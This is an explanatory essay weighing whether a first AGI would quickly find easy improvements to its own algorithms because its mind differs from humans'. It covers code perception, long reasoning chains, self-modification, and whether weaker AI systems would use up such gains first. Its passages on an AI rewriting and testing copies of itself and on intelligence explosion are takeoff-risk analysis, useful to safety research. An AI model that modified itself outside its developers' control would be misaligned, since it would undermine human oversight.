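# Would an AGI find easy improvements to its own algorithms because it thinks differently from humans?

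## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Since AI research is part of that work, an AGI could study its own algorithms and try to improve them. People have discussed this possibility since at least 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) starts from Good's passage and treats its central quantity, how much intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself, as an open problem.

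One specific claim in this larger debate is that the first AGI would quickly find easy improvements to its own algorithms that human researchers had missed, simply because it thinks differently from them. A person reading code holds a few things in mind at once and slowly works out what the program does. A machine that could follow far longer arguments, or see the structure of a program as directly as people see a face, might notice waste that people had missed in decades of looking. The claim does not imply an intelligence explosion, which could happen for other reasons, such as sheer numbers of machines.

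The claim has four parts:

1. The AGI sees improvements that people do not see.
2. Those improvements cost it little effort to find.
3. They lie in its own algorithms.
4. They are large.

Each part of the claim can be false while the others are true. A machine might find a geometric construction that no mathematician had thought of, with almost no effort, but be unable to use it in its own code. It might find a real flaw in its training procedure, but only after ten million trial runs. Or it might find hundreds of flaws in an afternoon, but improve by only a hundredth of one per cent from fixing each one. A striking discovery by a machine can therefore support one part of the claim without settling the others.

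### AGI, algorithm, program

Definitions of AGI vary. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines it as a system that roughly matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. The median human cannot do AI research, so a system could meet this definition and still be no use for improving itself. The claim that an AGI would find easy improvements to its own algorithms therefore needs a stricter definition that includes the ability to do AI research. The report also offers some support for the claim. Current models already exceed people in many respects, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks by the time it reaches human level at the rest, and its mix of strengths and weaknesses will differ from a person's.

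An algorithm is a method for computing something, and a program is one way of writing that method down for a machine. For example, each number in the Fibonacci sequence is the sum of the two before it. One algorithm finds the fiftieth number by working out the two before it from scratch, and each of those from scratch in turn, which takes about 41 billion separate calculations. Another starts at the beginning and keeps only the last two numbers, which takes about fifty. Writing the second algorithm in Python and then in C gives two programs for the same algorithm. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, uses the same two Fibonacci algorithms to illustrate a code modality, a proposed built-in faculty for perceiving programs, which would recognise both as in some sense the same piece of code.

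For a present-day AI system, "its own algorithms" covers what engineers write: the design of the neural network, the procedure that trains it and the software that runs it afterwards. The term excludes two other ways to improve the system, better data and a better division of labour among many agents, which Genewein and colleagues separate from improvements to code and designs. They group chip design with code, but the claim does not cover better chips, because chips are not algorithms.

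An easy gain is an improvement that a given searcher can find with little effort. Ease depends on who is searching, although the most common term in the literature, "low-hanging fruit", suggests that it is the same for everybody. What is easy for a chess engine is often hard for a grandmaster, and the dispute is about whether something similar holds for AI research.

### Four kinds of improvement

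Some gains grow with the size of the problem. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, compares every piece of a text with every other piece, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the work. Genewein and colleagues describe newer designs, such as Mamba, in which doubling the length only doubles the work. The advantage of these designs is therefore a thousand times bigger for a text of a million words than for a text of a thousand.

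A constant-factor gain is a speed-up by a fixed multiple, whatever the size of the problem. For example, an engineer might make a program run a third faster on both short and long texts by rearranging it so that the processor waits less for data.

Training efficiency is how little computation or data a system needs in training to reach a given level of performance. The standard example is AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computation needed to match it has since fallen about threefold a year, and a more recent estimate across many benchmarks is closer to sixfold a year. Most of the improvement came from many small changes, with few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer.

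The cost of running a trained model is separate from the cost of training it, because a developer pays for training once but pays to run the model every time somebody asks a question. An algorithmic improvement to running a model might, for example, give the same answers with half the arithmetic. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate the gain from such improvements at about threefold a year. Prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen faster, by a factor of five to thirteen a year on the estimates they cite, but some of that drop comes from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

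These kinds of improvement overlap. For example, a faster way of handling long texts may reduce the compute needed for both training and running a model. The distinction still matters because "the AGI improved its own algorithms" could mean any of them, and some are worth far more than others.

The yearly rates also give a rough sense of what counts as a "large" improvement. If developers already improve training efficiency threefold a year, an AGI that doubled it at once would save them seven or eight months of progress. At sixfold a year, it would save them less than five months. A tenfold improvement would save roughly fifteen months to two years. People have already found very large gains without an AGI. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance rose 43 million-fold between 1988 and 2003, with a factor of about 1,000 coming from better hardware and about 43,000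 from better algorithms. Those gains took fifteen years, and the claim is that an AGI could make comparable ones quickly and with little effort.

### What a different mind adds

An AGI would have several advantages over a human researcher that don't depend on thinking differently. Developers could run thousands of copies, each working faster than a person. It could also be better at research in the same way that some scientists are better than others.

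The difference effect consists of the gains an AGI would find because its abilities differ in kind from people's. It excludes gains found through copies, speed or greater general ability.

Earlier writers made similar distinctions. Sotala classes faster processing under hardware, copying under co-operation, and new mental modules under self-improvement. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 summary for an online reading group, describes the three kinds of superintelligence in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do things that people in practice cannot, without necessarily being better or faster at what people can do. Quality superintelligence is the closest of the three to the difference effect, but it is broader. Bostrom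 compares it to the gap between humans and other animals, and much of that gap presumably comes from greater ability rather than a different way of thinking.

Speed and copies can achieve a good deal on their own. Sotala points out that a mind running 10 per cent faster than a person gains more than a month of extra thinking each year. Copies help most when the work divides into parts. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, the usual formula for computer processors, which says that if a fraction *f* of a job can run in parallel, *n* processors speed it up by a factor of 1/((1−*f*)+*f*/*n*). If a tenth of the job must run in sequence, even a million processors cannot make it ten times faster. Teams of researchers face much the same limit. Still, Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AGI systems no better than people at AI research would speed it up through their greater numbers and speed.

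This is why the word "simply" matters in the claim. Without it, the question would be whether an AGI would find improvements at all, and the answer would almost certainly be yes, just as a laboratory with ten times the staff finds more than it did before. The word excludes gains that come from more copies, greater speed or greater skill. The test is to imagine one copy of the AGI, slowed to human pace, with the same overall research skill as a good human engineer. The difference effect covers any improvements that this copy would still find easily and the engineer would not.

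The timing would also differ. Gains from copies and speed grow with the amount of hardware the developers can afford, while a difference effect would appear in the first copy.

Long chains of inference, in which each step depends on the ones before, are a borderline case. The machine's advantage is one of speed if a person could follow the chain given a month and written notes, and one of kind if no person could follow it however long they had. In practice it may be hard to tell which applies, because no one tests what a human researcher could follow given a century.

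### A hundred improvements

Suppose there are 100 possible improvements to an AI system's algorithms, and people have already found the 30 that were easiest for them. Suppose also that 30 of the same 100 are easy for the machine. The number of easy improvements left when the machine starts looking depends on how much the two sets of 30 overlap.

| How the two orders of difficulty relate | Easy for the machine, already found by people | Easy gains left |
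|---|---|---|
| Identical | 30 | 0 |
| Unrelated | about 9 | about 21 |
| The machine finds easy only what people find hard | 0 | 30 |

The middle row assumes that difficulty for people has no bearing on difficulty for the machine. People will then have found about 30 per cent of the machine's easy improvements, the same share as of all improvements. That is 9 out of 30, which leaves 21, give or take two or so by chance. If people had found 90 of the 100 improvements before the machine arrived, only about 3 of the machine's easy ones would remain.

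So the number depends on how closely the two orders agree, and there are reasons to expect either low or high agreement. In 2012, Sotala supposed that an AGI might have little or no resemblance to the human psyche, which would make agreement low. But the systems that developers have built learn mostly from human writing. Genewein and colleagues list this as a possible obstacle to further progress, because such systems may be unable to form concepts that people do not already have. That would make the two orders agree more closely.

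The model also shows that counting a machine's discoveries is not enough to identify a difference effect. Suppose a machine ranks improvements exactly as people do but is more able, so that 50 of the 100 are easy for it. People have already found 30 of those 50, which leaves 20. That is almost the same as the 21 in the unrelated case, even though there is no difference effect. Copies and speed also move the machine further down the list that people are already working through, whereas a difference effect would give it a different list. To distinguish these cases, we have to look at which improvements the machine found and ask whether people would have found them next.

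The model leaves out the size of each improvement. Twenty-one gains of one per cent each multiply to an improvement of about 23 per cent, while 21 doublings multiply to a factor of about two million. The model also assumes that the AGI arrives all at once, with only people before it. Real AGI would have predecessors, and a weaker AI system that found the same improvements easy and the same ones hard could already have made most of the 21.

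### Three positions

People who expect easy gains think tasks would rank so differently by difficulty for an AGI than for humans that it would find many large improvements easy to make. They predict that a single early AGI, on modest hardware, would soon make big improvements to code that experts had worked on for years, and that progress would jump at about the time it arrived.

Others hold that the people, tools and weaker AI systems that led up to the AGI would already have made the easy improvements. One participant in *Superintelligence 6*, a later discussion in the same reading group, thought that reaching human-level intelligence would probably mean using every source of improvement within reach. On this view, the gains come year by year before AGI rather than in a jump when it arrives.

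The remaining position is that AI research is limited by experiments and the computing power to run them, not by a lack of ideas. Genewein and colleagues note that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results. If that is right, hardly any of the hundred improvements is easy for anyone, because most of the effort goes into finding out whether an idea works. An AGI would then produce thousands of promising ideas, but the number that turned out to be real improvements would rise only about as fast as the computing power available to test them.

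## The case that a different mind would find easy gains

People evolved the ability to recognise faces but had no reason to evolve one for reading programs. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Yudkowsky compares a human programmer to a painter who is blind and has no visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. The painter could still produce a picture by working out where each dot of colour should go, but it would take a long time, and a sighted person would see mistakes in the picture at a glance.

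The case for easy gains rests on comparing human AI experts to blind painters and an AGI to a sighted one. If the experts all lack an ability that the AGI has, their failure to find an improvement is only weak evidence about what the AGI would find, even though decades of expert work would normally suggest that the easy improvements are gone.

The human brain is badly suited to some tasks, such as arithmetic. In 2013, Yudkowsky pointed out that people multiply far worse than the brain's raw computing power would suggest. A crude estimate puts that power at about 10¹⁶ operations a second, yet most people need pen and paper to multiply two four-digit numbers. A pocket calculator does it instantly with a tiny fraction of that power. A machine could find a lot that people had missed if much of AI research resembles multiplication in this respect, but people may already be well suited to the work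 if it is more like recognising faces.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a more general version of the argument. Some people cannot recognise a simple tune, although their other abilities are normal. Recognising tunes therefore seems to need specialised brain circuits, and general intelligence doesn't make up for their absence. There may also be useful talents that no human has the circuits for. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom thinks digital minds could have dedicated software, comparable to human vision, for subjects that people can only approach through slow general reasoning.

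Sotala explains that specialised faculties help so much because many problems that are intractable in general have special cases with regularities that an algorithm can exploit to solve them quickly. He concludes that a mind able to design new faculties for itself might eventually outperform people in any domain, even on hardware no better than a brain. That would be a difference effect, since it doesn't depend on running faster or running more copies.

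People may also have missed some improvements because of their habits of thought. Sotala gives the example of someone who is asked how much a company will grow in the next five years and instead answers the easier question of how fast it has grown so far. An AI researcher might make the same mistake by assuming that an idea which failed on a small model would fail on a large one. A machine without this habit could revisit ideas that people had wrongly dropped. But Sotala also reports that more intelligent people are less prone to some major biases, such as overconfidence, so part of this advantage may come from greater ability rather than a different kind of mind.

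### Long chains of inference

The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimates that people can hold about four items in mind at once, and Bostrom's figure is four or five. An item can be large, as when a strong chess player remembers a familiar arrangement of pieces as a single item. But the limit still matters in programming. If a program wastes time because of how six facts in six different files combine, a programmer cannot hold all six in mind at once, and may not notice having lost track of one.

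Errors also build up over a chain of reasoning. If each step is independently correct with probability *p*, and one wrong step ruins the argument, then an argument of *n* steps holds with probability *p*ⁿ. The table shows how quickly this probability falls as *n* grows.

| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 1,000 steps | Length with an even chance of success |
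|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

If a mind's reliability at each step of an argument rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent, it makes a tenth as many errors and can complete arguments ten times as long with the same chance of success. Suppose finding an improvement takes an argument of 500 steps. A researcher with 99 per cent reliability would complete it about once in 150 attempts, and one with 99.9 per cent reliability about three times in five. So a modest gain in reliability could make an improvement that almost nobody finds fairly easy to find.

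The formula exaggerates the problem for people, because they check their work. Catching nine errors in ten before moving on has the same effect as making a tenth as many errors in the first place. Checking therefore makes human reasoning much more reliable, although it takes time.

Yudkowsky has two reasons for expecting machines to sustain longer chains of reasoning. One is that computer programs carry out long tasks without the errors people make when they are distracted or their short-term memory overflows. The other is that computers have more "serial causal depth", his term for the number of events that can happen one after another. Neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so the brain can take at most about a hundred sequential steps in a second, however many neurons work in parallel. A processor from 2013 could perform about 10¹⁴ sequential steps in a day. If people had talked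 without a pause for the last 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, they would have made only about 10¹² remarks.

A processor step is much simpler than a remark, so these figures don't mean that a computer thinks a hundred times more in a day than humanity has ever said. By 2013, Yudkowsky himself no longer expected faster hardware to matter much for self-improvement, because he thought better algorithms would contribute more.

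The 2002 paper has a stronger argument for a difference in kind. The brain seems to retrieve memories by comparing a new experience with a huge number of old ones at once. A designer working with ordinary processors might choose a method that used less computation and took many steps in sequence. Such a system might miss associations that seem obvious to people, and make up for it with longer chains of reasoning. Yudkowsky describes this as a way for an AI to get by with weaker associations, but it is also a reason why the improvements that are hard for people to find might not be the ones that are hard for an AI. For such a system, an improvement that took 500 careful steps could be easier to find than one that took a single flash of recognition.

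However, Yudkowsky warns that an AI would not automatically have the strengths of ordinary programs. Its thoughts would be built from program steps, roughly as a person's are built from the activity of cells. A processor can carry out every multiplication perfectly while the system running on it draws a false conclusion. The reliability of each step in an AGI's reasoning would therefore have to be measured, as it must be for present models.

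### Seeing what a program does

In *What is a codic cortex?* (2000), Yudkowsky describes how people read code. They go line by line, work out from the lines what larger pieces do, and then conclude that the whole program does its job. Unless the program is very small, they lose track of how the pieces correspond and start reasoning about what the code is supposed to do instead of what it does.

An AI with a code modality would instead see all the code at once, up to the limits of its working memory. For example, a program may crash if it tries to follow a reference that points to nothing, so programmers add a check for this. A person has to look for a missing check, but the AI would notice it as people notice the edge of a knife, and only afterwards think about what it meant. Yudkowsky suggests that one way to build this is to simulate each line on about a hundred typical inputs and a thousand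 random ones, which would give the AI an overall picture of how the line behaves. The modality would only perceive code, so other parts of the mind would have to write it.

His test case is the pair of Fibonacci algorithms. In Python, the recursive one, which calls itself, looks like this:

```
def fib(n):
    if n < 2:
        return n
    return fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)
```

The iterative one goes round a loop:

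```
def fib(n):
    a, b = 0, 1
    for i in range(n):
        a, b = b, a + b
    return a
```

Both give 832,040 as the thirtieth number. The loop uses 30 additions. The recursive program makes 2,692,537 calls, because each call above the bottom level makes two more. If *C*(*n*) is the number of calls for the *n*th number, then *C*(*n*) = 1 + *C*(*n* − 1) + *C*(*n* − 2), which equals twice the next Fibonacci number, minus one. Almost all of these calls repeat earlier work. For example, the program calculates the tenth number 10,946 times.

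Yudkowsky asks what a mind would have to perceive to see these two programs as the same piece of code. His answer draws on the psychology of colour. An apple reflects different light at noon than at sunset, but it looks red both times. Natural light varies in three independent ways, and people have three kinds of colour receptor, just enough to correct for the variation. Natural surfaces vary in five to seven ways, so three receptors cannot tell them all apart, but they do let people recognise the same object in different light. Yudkowsky concludes that a sense should pick out what stays constant.

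The two Fibonacci programs look very different. One calls itself and stores no numbers for later use, while the other loops and stores two numbers as it goes. Both compute each number from the two before it, starting with two given numbers. A code modality would have to extract this shared pattern of dependence and ignore the names, the layout and the order of the work.

The AI would also need to perceive how each program moves through the pattern, much as people see both that a tilted chess pawn is the same pawn and that somebody has tilted it. Seeing that the programs compute the same thing lets the AI safely replace one with the other, and seeing that one of them repeats so much work gives it a reason to.

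Any computer science student can find the waste in this example, so it doesn't show that a code modality would discover anything new. The argument works only if large programs contain similar waste that people cannot see, perhaps because the repeated work is spread over many files. Sotala gives some support for this by citing the software engineer Frederick Brooks, who in 1987 named invisibility as one of the essential difficulties of software. No picture of a large program covers more than a small part of it, so a programmer can't check it the way an architect can look at a drawing of a building and notice that a door opens onto a staircase.

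The comparison with sight is imperfect because a picture of a wall still looks like a wall after someone changes a few dots, while changing one plus sign to a minus in the Fibonacci program makes it compute something else. A modality that ignores small details might therefore miss the one that matters. Computer scientists have also proved that no program can tell, for every possible pair of programs, whether the two compute the same thing.

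Yudkowsky's paper contains an answer to the second problem. He thinks a modality that worked equally well on every possible program would probably be a mistake. Beyond the first layer of the retina, human vision works only on the kinds of images the natural world produces. A code modality could likewise handle the programs people normally write and fail on strange ones. But he accepts that the fragility of code makes the task very difficult.

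Yudkowsky argues that an AI with such a faculty might become a better programmer than any human before it matched people in general intelligence. But the first AGI would need to have the faculty already or acquire it quickly. In the 2002 paper, human programmers build it, and Yudkowsky doubts that they could do so early in a project. A system might also develop something similar by training on enough code, without anyone designing it.

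### Reading and changing its own code

An AGI could read its own source code, alter a copy of itself and see what happened. People can't do this with their brains. As Yudkowsky notes, we can think about our thoughts but not about individual neurons, and we can't directly observe how we form memories or what controls our attention.

Sotala describes how an AGI might use this access. In the simplest case, it would read a paper about a faster version of an algorithm it already used and switch to it. It could also create thousands or even millions of modified copies of itself, test them for a long time and delete the ones that were no better. If a change made it better at recognising patterns, it might notice more inefficiencies, and fixing those would free computing time to search for more.

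Most of this gives the AGI no advantage over its developers, though. They can also read its code, run altered copies, and adopt algorithms from published papers. An AGI can access its own workings in a way that a person trying to improve their own brain can't, but the relevant comparison is with a person trying to improve the AGI. Testing a million copies also depends on having the copies and the hardware to run them, so it isn't an advantage of thinking differently.

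However, developers cannot build new faculties into themselves. Yudkowsky imagines the chess champion Garry Kasparov connecting his brain to a computer and writing search programs that fed directly into his intuition about a position. An AGI might do something similar with a program for analysing code, while a developer with the same program would have to read its output from a screen, a little at a time. Sotala adds that improving the part of the mind that designs new faculties would have an especially large effect. Self-access could thus widen a small difference between the AGI and people.

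Yudkowsky distinguishes four stages in an AI's understanding of code:

1. It can rewrite code without changing the algorithm.
2. It can see that two different pieces of code serve the same purpose, such as two ways of storing a list.
3. It can connect an algorithm with measurements of how useful the results are, so it could in principle invent and test new algorithms.
4. It understands how each part contributes to its intelligence, and could add a new kind of part.

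He stresses that the ability to invent algorithms doesn't guarantee that they will be better than the programmers' own.

Ordinary software reached the lowest stage long ago. Optimising compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions and make them faster in the process, have largely replaced tuning by hand. They do this through speed and immunity to boredom, without real understanding. Yudkowsky expects an early AI to start with similar work, on small parts of itself where programmers can supply a clear measure of success. This could be valuable because people find such work tedious and tend to neglect it. But a compiler has a fixed set of routines and can make no further improvements once it has applied them all, so bigger gains would require the later stages.

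In 2013, Yudkowsky also gave a reason to expect one of those gains to be large. He thought it extremely plausible that the first AI designed by people would take far more sequential steps than its thinking required. Better algorithms could then make it think very much faster, although perhaps only once. This argument addresses the last two parts of the claim, that the improvements are in the AGI's own algorithms and that they are large. It was a judgement, and he didn't estimate how much time would be wasted.

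The argument from self-access depends on how easily an AGI could understand and modify itself. Sotala mentions that intelligence may have no compact theory and may consist of many separate tricks, in which case improving it might be slow. He also cites an argument by the AI researcher Richard Loosemore that a mind's overall behaviour may not follow in any simple way from the behaviour of its parts. If so, the AGI could learn little from reading its code about which changes would help, and would have to try them out. Present systems already have this problem to some extent. Engineers can read the code that trains a neural network, but much of what the network does depends on billions of numbers learned in training.

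### Paper, tools and teams

People already have ways around their mental limits. A mathematician proves an intermediate result, writes it down and then treats it as a single step. Similarly, programmers test a function and then use it without thinking about its contents. Both methods divide a long chain of reasoning into short ones and catch errors before they build up. One participant in *Superintelligence 5* made a similar point, that if working memory is like a sheet of paper to write on, people more or less have that already.

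Another participant replied that a computer can read or overwrite a memory the size of a library within seconds. A person would probably need more than a lifetime to copy it out once by hand. That is true, but it is mainly an argument about speed, which the difference effect excludes.

A better reply is that paper stores ideas without comparing them. A person can consider all six pairs among four ideas held in mind, but forty notes on a page make 780 pairs, so the reader has to choose which to consider. If an improvement depends on an unexpected connection between two distant notes, the reader may never look at them together. A mind that could hold all forty at once might notice the connection immediately.

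Machines also need computing power to compare items in memory, so more storage doesn't by itself give an AGI a large, useful working memory. A third participant suggested that human working memory may be small because the number of combinations grows so quickly. If a mind had to consider every possible order of the items it was holding, five items would give 120 orders and nine would give 362,880. A machine with such a memory might need thousands of times more computing power to get from five items to nine.

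Teams are another way to extend a person's reach, and Yudkowsky discusses a chess match that tested how well they work. In 1999, Kasparov played over the internet against a "World Team" of more than fifty thousand people who took part at least once. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and about five thousand people voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best individual members could have, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky attributes the loss to the players being able to exchange only words, since no one could copy their whole understanding of a position into a hundred other heads. He later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which substantially weakens the evidence.

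The match also gives some support to the other side, since the team did much better than its members could have done alone. But teams, like copies, help little when each step depends on the one before, because each member has to understand the previous member's work before continuing. Sotala adds that organisations tend to become less efficient as they grow, and that they cannot design new mental faculties for their members.

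People can extend their reach a long way with these aids, but using them takes time and coordination. A laboratory might spend a month on careful notes and testing for an idea that already looks promising, but it can't do that for ten thousand ideas that probably won't work. If an AGI could check each of those ideas reliably in its head, some of them would be easy for it but still take people too much time and coordination.

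### Whether a person could follow any argument

According to the universality objection, no mind can think anything that a human could not eventually think. The physicist David Deutsch is well known for a version in which people are "universal explainers" who can understand anything that can be explained. Yudkowsky discusses a similar idea from Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, the "General Intelligence Theorem", under which a mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable.

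The idea resembles the well-established principle in computer science that one sufficiently flexible computer can imitate any other, if it has enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can also follow the steps of any program. On this view, a person could retrace whatever reasoning led an AGI to an improvement, so the AGI's only advantages would be speed and memory.

Yudkowsky replies with a thought experiment about a person who cannot understand linear algebra but is immortal and never gets bored. With an endless paper tape, this person could in principle simulate by hand a machine that was simulating the mathematician John von Neumann. The simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but the person still wouldn't. Being able to carry out any computation is therefore different from having a brain that represents the subject in a useful way.

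The claim about easy gains doesn't depend on whether anybody can learn linear algebra with enough time and interest, as a defender of universality could argue, because the claim concerns how long the work takes. At one call per second, a person would need a month without sleep to work through the recursive Fibonacci program for the thirtieth number. At one step per second, the same person would need about three million years to carry out the 10¹⁴ steps that a 2013 processor could take in a day. Humans may therefore never find some improvements that are within their reach in principle.

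Universality does affect how we classify the gains. If it is true, long chains of inference are no longer a borderline case and count as an advantage of speed. The test of slowing one copy of the AGI to human pace is more useful here, because nobody has to decide what a person could understand in a million years. The slowed copy would lose the benefit of a fast processor, but it would still make fewer errors per step if it was more reliable to begin with, and it would still see at a glance a structure that an engineer needed a day to work out.

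## The case that the easy gains would already be taken

According to the prior-depletion argument, weaker AI systems would be at work in AI research before an AGI joined it, and some of them might share its unusual abilities. Developers would have used those systems to make the improvements that such abilities make easy, leaving few for the AGI. The AGI would therefore be in a different position from the sighted painter in Yudkowsky's comparison, who joins a profession in which everyone else is blind.

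Someone who accepts this argument can also accept most of the case for easy gains, including that machines may well find things in code that people would miss for decades. The argument is only about which machine finds them first.

The argument holds if systems with the relevant abilities exist for some time before AGI and developers use them to improve AI code during that time. Developers would have a strong incentive to do this, since even a small saving is worth a lot to them, so the dispute is mostly about whether such systems would exist before AGI.

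### What developers use up on the way

Bostrom describes the speed of improvement with a simple formula, which *Superintelligence 6* gives as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. The claim that an AGI would find easy gains means that recalcitrance will be low when it starts work on its own algorithms.

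Bostrom gives some reasons to expect low recalcitrance around human level. A human-level AI might improve greatly by reading the whole internet quickly, or its developers might buy it many times more hardware. One participant in the reading group asked why a system that could read so fast wouldn't have read most of the internet already, while it was still learning to read. Similarly, if extra hardware was cheap and useful, the developers would have bought it earlier. The point about reading has held up, because developers trained language models on much of the public internet when the models were still far below human level.

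But everybody knew that the internet and the hardware existed. Developers can't fix a program's flaws if they don't know about them. For the argument to cover flaws that no human can see, some machine must be able to detect them before AGI exists.

Another participant thought this likely, because the first good optimiser of algorithms doesn't have to be a full AI with goals in the real world. It could work on its own source code as an abstract task, without the far harder job of understanding people, physics or the hardware it runs on. Yudkowsky himself, in his account of the code modality, thought superhuman programming might come before general intelligence. In that case, the flaws that the code modality makes obvious would be gone before there was an AGI.

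A narrow optimiser would probably not find every kind of improvement, though. It could easily check whether a rewritten program gives the same answers in less time, but judging whether a new training method will produce a more capable system is much harder, and may take something close to general intelligence to do well. Constant-factor gains would therefore run out first, and some new training methods might remain undiscovered until the AGI arrives.

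### Abilities that appear only past a threshold

One reply is that some abilities may arrive all at once. A third participant in the reading group suggested that AI systems below a certain level might be unable to read at all, in which case the first one that could read would still have the whole internet to learn from. The participant admitted that someone would then have to explain why the ability appeared so suddenly.

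*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, describes one possible explanation, a "missing gear" without which the rest of a machine doesn't work. Its example is whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a brain. Completing 99 per cent of the work would presumably give far less than 99 per cent of the brain's abilities. If seeing flaws in code depends on such a gear, weaker systems will find none of the gains, leaving the AGI to find them all.

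Human evolution is the usual evidence for thresholds, because humans and chimpanzees are closely related but only humans do science. The research group AI Impacts doubts that this tells us much about AI. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that evolution was selecting for short-term physical and social success, and humans may not be disproportionately better at that than earlier hominids were. If evolution had been selecting for scientific ability, it might have produced a chimp-sized brain that was somewhat worse at science than ours. AI developers aim directly at research ability, so they are more likely to build a system slightly worse than humans at research before they build one that matches us.

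The prior-depletion argument is harder to make if superintelligence comes from a very different design from today's language models, one that works more like a brain, as *Foom & Doom 1* predicts. Years of work by language models on their own code might then do little to improve the new system, because hardly any humans or machines would have searched its algorithms for improvements. Developers could still run their existing tools on the new code, and early versions would presumably be weaker than later ones. But developers would have much less time to find the easy improvements.

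### Lending a machine's abilities to people

The first AGI will probably be far better than people at some skills by the time it matches them at the rest. AI Impacts discusses an argument that such uneven skills could cause sudden jumps, using self-driving cars as an example. Nobody will let a car drive itself until it is safe in all circumstances, and by then it may be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when such cars become common. By the same reasoning, the first AGI might be vastly better than people at finding waste in code, and AI algorithms might suddenly improve.

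AI Impacts answers that new technology can usually help people before it replaces them. Drivers already use computers to find their way, so self-driving cars won't cause a sudden improvement in navigation. Similarly, a machine that was good at spotting wasteful code could help long before it could do the rest of a researcher's job. It would point out the wasteful lines, and an engineer would decide what to do about them.

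AI Impacts also notes an exception, since a computer with fast reactions that can't drive safely can't lend its speed to a human driver. So it matters whether seeing code is more like navigation or reaction speed. Finding a repeated calculation in a finished program looks like navigation, because the tool only has to report its location. Designing a new algorithm may be closer to reaction speed, if the designer has to see the consequences of each choice while making it. An engineer who read those consequences off a screen would lose most of the benefit. Developers might get round the problem by giving this ability to a weaker AI system already doing some of the design work.

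A related argument is that a new technology can "start high" on some measure. The first aeroplane was already about 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build one the width of an atom first. The first code modality might likewise be very good from the start. AI Impacts replies that a new trait that matters should also affect some broader measure that people were already improving in other ways. Here, that measure might be the cost of training a model to a given level. An entirely new code modality could lower that cost by no more than the previous year's ideas did.

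AI Impacts also considers small technical advances that would be worth a great deal. Suppose guns were a hundred times more useful if their bullets travelled just over 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would then spend up to about a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so bullet speed might jump without a jump in value for money. The same could happen with AI code. If developers knew that a machine able to perceive programs would be worth billions, they would spend heavily to build one early, and the gains it found would have been expensive.

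### How rare large jumps are

AI Impacts measures a jump in a technology by how many years of earlier progress it equals. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare on measures that people care about. The group had verified around five, including nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and knew of several other likely cases, but it had not finished its investigation. It was not convinced by any of the arguments that AI would be an exception, though it considered the question open.

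This is good evidence against a very large jump, but the claim about easy gains could be true without one. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, ten years of progress is a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. An AGI that made its own training ten times more efficient in its first week would have gained only about two years of progress. Most people would still call that a large and sudden improvement, though it is well short of ten years. AI Impacts also describes a smaller jump in AI, in which the best chess programs gained a bit over five years of progress at once in 2007. An equivalent jump in training efficiency would be a factor of about 240.

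### Whether a crowded field hides small ideas with big effects

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, debated Yudkowsky in writing in 2021 about how suddenly AI would improve. He argued that making something valuable generally takes a lot of work, and that more people work on a problem when the rewards are bigger, so a big, well-funded field is unlikely to have overlooked a small idea with a large effect. The Wright brothers could make a breakthrough with few resources partly because the first aeroplanes were worth so little that hardly anyone else was trying. AI research is now very valuable, so Christiano expects it to progress in many steps, each needing a good deal of work.

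*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account of the debate, says that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff, meaning a very rapid rise in AI's abilities and effects, about a one-in-three chance. According to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, he expects an intelligence explosion but no jump in ability when human-level AI arrives, while Yudkowsky expects both. So the prior-depletion argument is compatible with very fast progress, as long as that progress starts before AGI.

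One objection to Christiano is that whether a field looks crowded depends on where we draw its boundary. Many people were working on flight in 1900 if we include balloons and airships, but few were working on heavier-than-air machines. If a small group builds AGI with an unusual method, historians could say afterwards that few people had worked on that method, even though many had worked on AI. Christiano answers that a small group sometimes overtakes everyone else on a task people care about, but that such cases are rare and account for a small share of progress. He thinks a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one, and in a big field it attracts heavy investment before it overtakes the old one.

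That is a reasonable answer about technology in general, but the claim about easy gains concerns improvements that people overlook because human minds share blind spots. If a hundred thousand researchers have the same blind spots, they have searched the field less thoroughly than we would expect from their number, and adding more researchers will not remove those blind spots. A reader of Muehlhauser and Salamon's draft *Intelligence Explosion* made a similar point about copies of an AI, suggesting that a billion Einsteins might all ignore quantum physics.

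In the model of a hundred possible improvements, suppose more researchers join the field and raise the number that people have found from 30 to 60. If the machine's order of difficulty is unrelated to ours, the number of its 30 easy improvements still unfound falls from about 21 to about 12. If the machine finds easy only what people find hardest, all 30 remain. The number of easy improvements left for the machine therefore depends on how similarly people and machines think, which is the point in dispute. Christiano's argument is less vulnerable to this objection when the researchers include machines.

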